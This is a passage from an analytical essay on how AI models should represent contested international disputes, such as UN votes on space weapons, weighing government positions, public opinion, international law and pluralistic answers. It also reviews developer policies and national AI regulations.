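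Treating people equally avoids this imbalance, but the 84% in the table doesn't really treat them equally. It assigns each government's vote to everyone who lives under it, including children, dissidents and people who have never heard of the resolution. China and India make up about 36% of the total. If only 60% of people in every country agreed with their government's yes or no vote and the other 40% took the opposite view, support excluding abstentions would fall from 85% to 57%.

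When nobody has polled the public, governments' positions are sometimes the best available guide to public opinion. A model that relies on them should report how many people live under the governments that support a position, without describing those people as supporters.

The alternative is to give the public's views priority over the government's. Governments may not speak for their people, even in democracies. The American government's vote on the right to food is one example. Argentina changed its vote on space weapons after an election in which space weapons were surely not a major issue. In a country without free elections, the official position may be even less closely tied to public opinion.

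Most people have no settled opinion on whether the Conference on Disarmament should start negotiating, so a poll's results would depend heavily on how it described the issue. People in repressive states may also give pollsters answers they consider safe. Polls are still worth using carefully. Where a good one exists, a model can report that a government and its public disagree, as it could for the United States on food. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* identifies an opportunity for work on the range of views within a group. Such work would also let a model show disagreement within a country.

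### Could international law decide?

A developer could have the model apply international law or human rights instead of counting governments or people. This is appealing when one state invades another, because a count shouldn't decide whether the victim has a case. Nearly every state has also accepted the UN Charter, so a model that applies the Charter's rule against conquest isn't imposing one country's values on the rest.

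Governments that dislike this standard can object that powerful states shaped much of the law, apply it selectively and often disagree about what it means. The American position on the right to food, for example, is a legal argument. Selective enforcement is a good reason to apply the same rule to every state, which a model could do more consistently than governments. The disagreement about meaning is harder to answer, and a model should be more cautious where courts and treaties leave a question open.

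The law settles only part of the argument about space. The Outer Space Treaty already bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons, and A/RES/79/21 is largely about what new rules to make. Russia's delegate objected to the rival text, saying that repeating the ban on weapons of mass destruction could seem to "legitimize" other weapons in space. Existing law doesn't determine whether that worry is a good reason to vote no.

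A model also can't treat the 128 votes as having made law, because the resolution doesn't bind the 50 governments that opposed it.

### Declining to take sides

The best argument for a model refusing to choose between governments is that it avoids pushing millions of users towards the same conclusion on questions that nobody elected its developer to settle, such as the future of space law. This argument is stronger for a widely used chatbot than for a newspaper columnist, whose readers know they are getting one person's opinion.

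A model that refuses to give a verdict still has to decide which arguments to mention, in what order, and whether to write "Falklands" or "Malvinas". It can also misstate facts by treating them as matters of opinion. For example, in April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on weapons in space that the United States and Japan had introduced. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, according to UN Geneva (2024). A model that takes no position on whether the veto was justified should still say that Russia cast it.

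Chemical weapons are a more serious example. In December 2024 the Assembly condemned their use in Syria and several other countries, by 161 votes to 9 with 15 abstentions. If a user asks whether anyone used chemical weapons in Syria, giving the two sides equal space would mislead because international inspectors have documented such attacks, not because of the 161 votes. A model also shouldn't assume that all nine opponents deny the attacks, since they may have objected to something else in a long text.

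Sorensen and colleagues recognise that Overton pluralism can lead to false balance, and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. Support and certainty should be stated separately, because a claim can have many governments behind it and little evidence, or the reverse.

On the space resolution, a short answer along these lines might be:

> Governments broadly agree on preventing an arms race in space but disagree about how. China, Russia and 126 other states voted for this text, which calls for binding agreements and welcomes a Chinese and Russian draft treaty. The United States and 49 others voted against it. Washington says the draft treaty can't be verified and leaves out some ground-based weapons. Britain would start with rules on how states behave. Many governments also supported a rival US-backed text on weapons of mass destruction in space, which Russia voted against.

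This answer isn't perfectly neutral. Ending on Russia's no vote makes Russia look worse, though omitting the vote would make it look better. The answer also leaves out the eight abstentions. But each statement is either clearly attributed or supported by a record, and the user can ask for any government's case in more detail.

If the user then asks how the model would vote, it could explain that someone who thinks any binding treaty is better than none has a reason to vote yes, while someone who thinks an unverifiable treaty would restrain only honest states has a reason to vote no. If the model then chooses, it should make clear that its choice is a judgment and give the deciding reason.

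### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI still described it as its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). The February 2025 version tells models to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, according to the list of rules in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule about perspectives resembles steerable pluralism, while the objectivity rule could fit either an Overton-style answer or a refusal to take sides.

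Both rules are defaults that a user can change, for example by asking for only the Chinese case on space weapons. OpenAI says users and developers can override most of its guidelines, within limits it sets. The r
ules' names don't specify whether "spectrum" means the range of views among American parties, governments or the world's publics.

OpenAI's test of political bias covers a narrow political spectrum. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a summary of a news report, describes about 500 questions based on American party platforms and "culturally salient issues", each written in five political variations. A model could pass the test by treating Republicans and Democrats alike, yet still favour India over Pakistan on Kashmir.

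The report criticises OpenAI for never defining bias. The test instead checks for behaviours, including expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side of a contested topic. A researcher could adapt the check for one-sided coverage to international disputes by replacing the American parties with the governments involved.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give balanced information on contested political questions and to be reticent about their own opinions, but adds that this doesn't justify false balance. This is close to the approach recommended above, and it too leaves open whose positions a balanced answer must include.

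### What governments require

President Trump's executive order of July 2025 barred what the administration called "woke" AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking" in the AI that the government buys. It didn't directly regulate what companies offer the public, although a company that wants government business may find it easier to change its model for everybody than to maintain two versions.

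A model could be neutral in this sense, treating both American parties fairly, and still take the American side in every foreign dispute. Some federal work might even require that, since an official drafting a statement on space weapons needs the American position. But the official also needs an accurate account of the Chinese and Russian case, which a ban on partisan bias doesn't guarantee.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that endangers national security, harms the country's image or encourages separatism. Those rules would be hard to reconcile with a service that gave Taiwan's independence and Beijing's claim equal treatment, or with an Overton-pluralistic answer about Xinjiang that presented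 foreign governments' accusations as reasonable.

The two countries' rules therefore differ in what they regulate as well as in how strict they are. The American order addressed partisan slant in models the government buys, while the Chinese measures limit which positions on China a public chatbot can present. Neither requires a model to represent other states fairly. The Chinese measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but a company that applied them everywhere would also limit what users abroad can read.

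### Would national models help?

Governments invest in their own "sovereign AI" partly because they worry about a foreign model's viewpoint. They may also want a model that works well in the national language, keeps official data in the country and can't be cut off by a foreign company.

If every model has a default position, a country has some reason to prefer a model whose makers answer to its own laws and voters. But the government could make that model promote official views, replacing a foreign slant with its own. Independent management and open training data would reduce that risk. For example, Switzerland's federal institutes of technology released a model called Apertus in September 2025 and let outsiders examine its training data.

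Building a model at home also doesn't guarantee that it represents the country well, as the earlier results for Russia's GigaChat and France's Mistral Large show. Supporters of national models can reasonably reply that they wanted control over the model rather than a model with national opinions. But a government that wants its position represented accurately may get more from giving a good foreign model official documents than from training a weaker model of its own.

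Having a variety of national models wouldn't necessarily make individual answers cover more viewpoints. If Japan, Brazil and Egypt each had a model that favoured its own government, the models would differ from one another, but most users would see only one side. Before paying for a model, a ministry could test it for this by asking, in the national language, about 20 disputes that involve its own country and 20 that don't. People who know the disputes could then check whether the answers state every party's case accurately.
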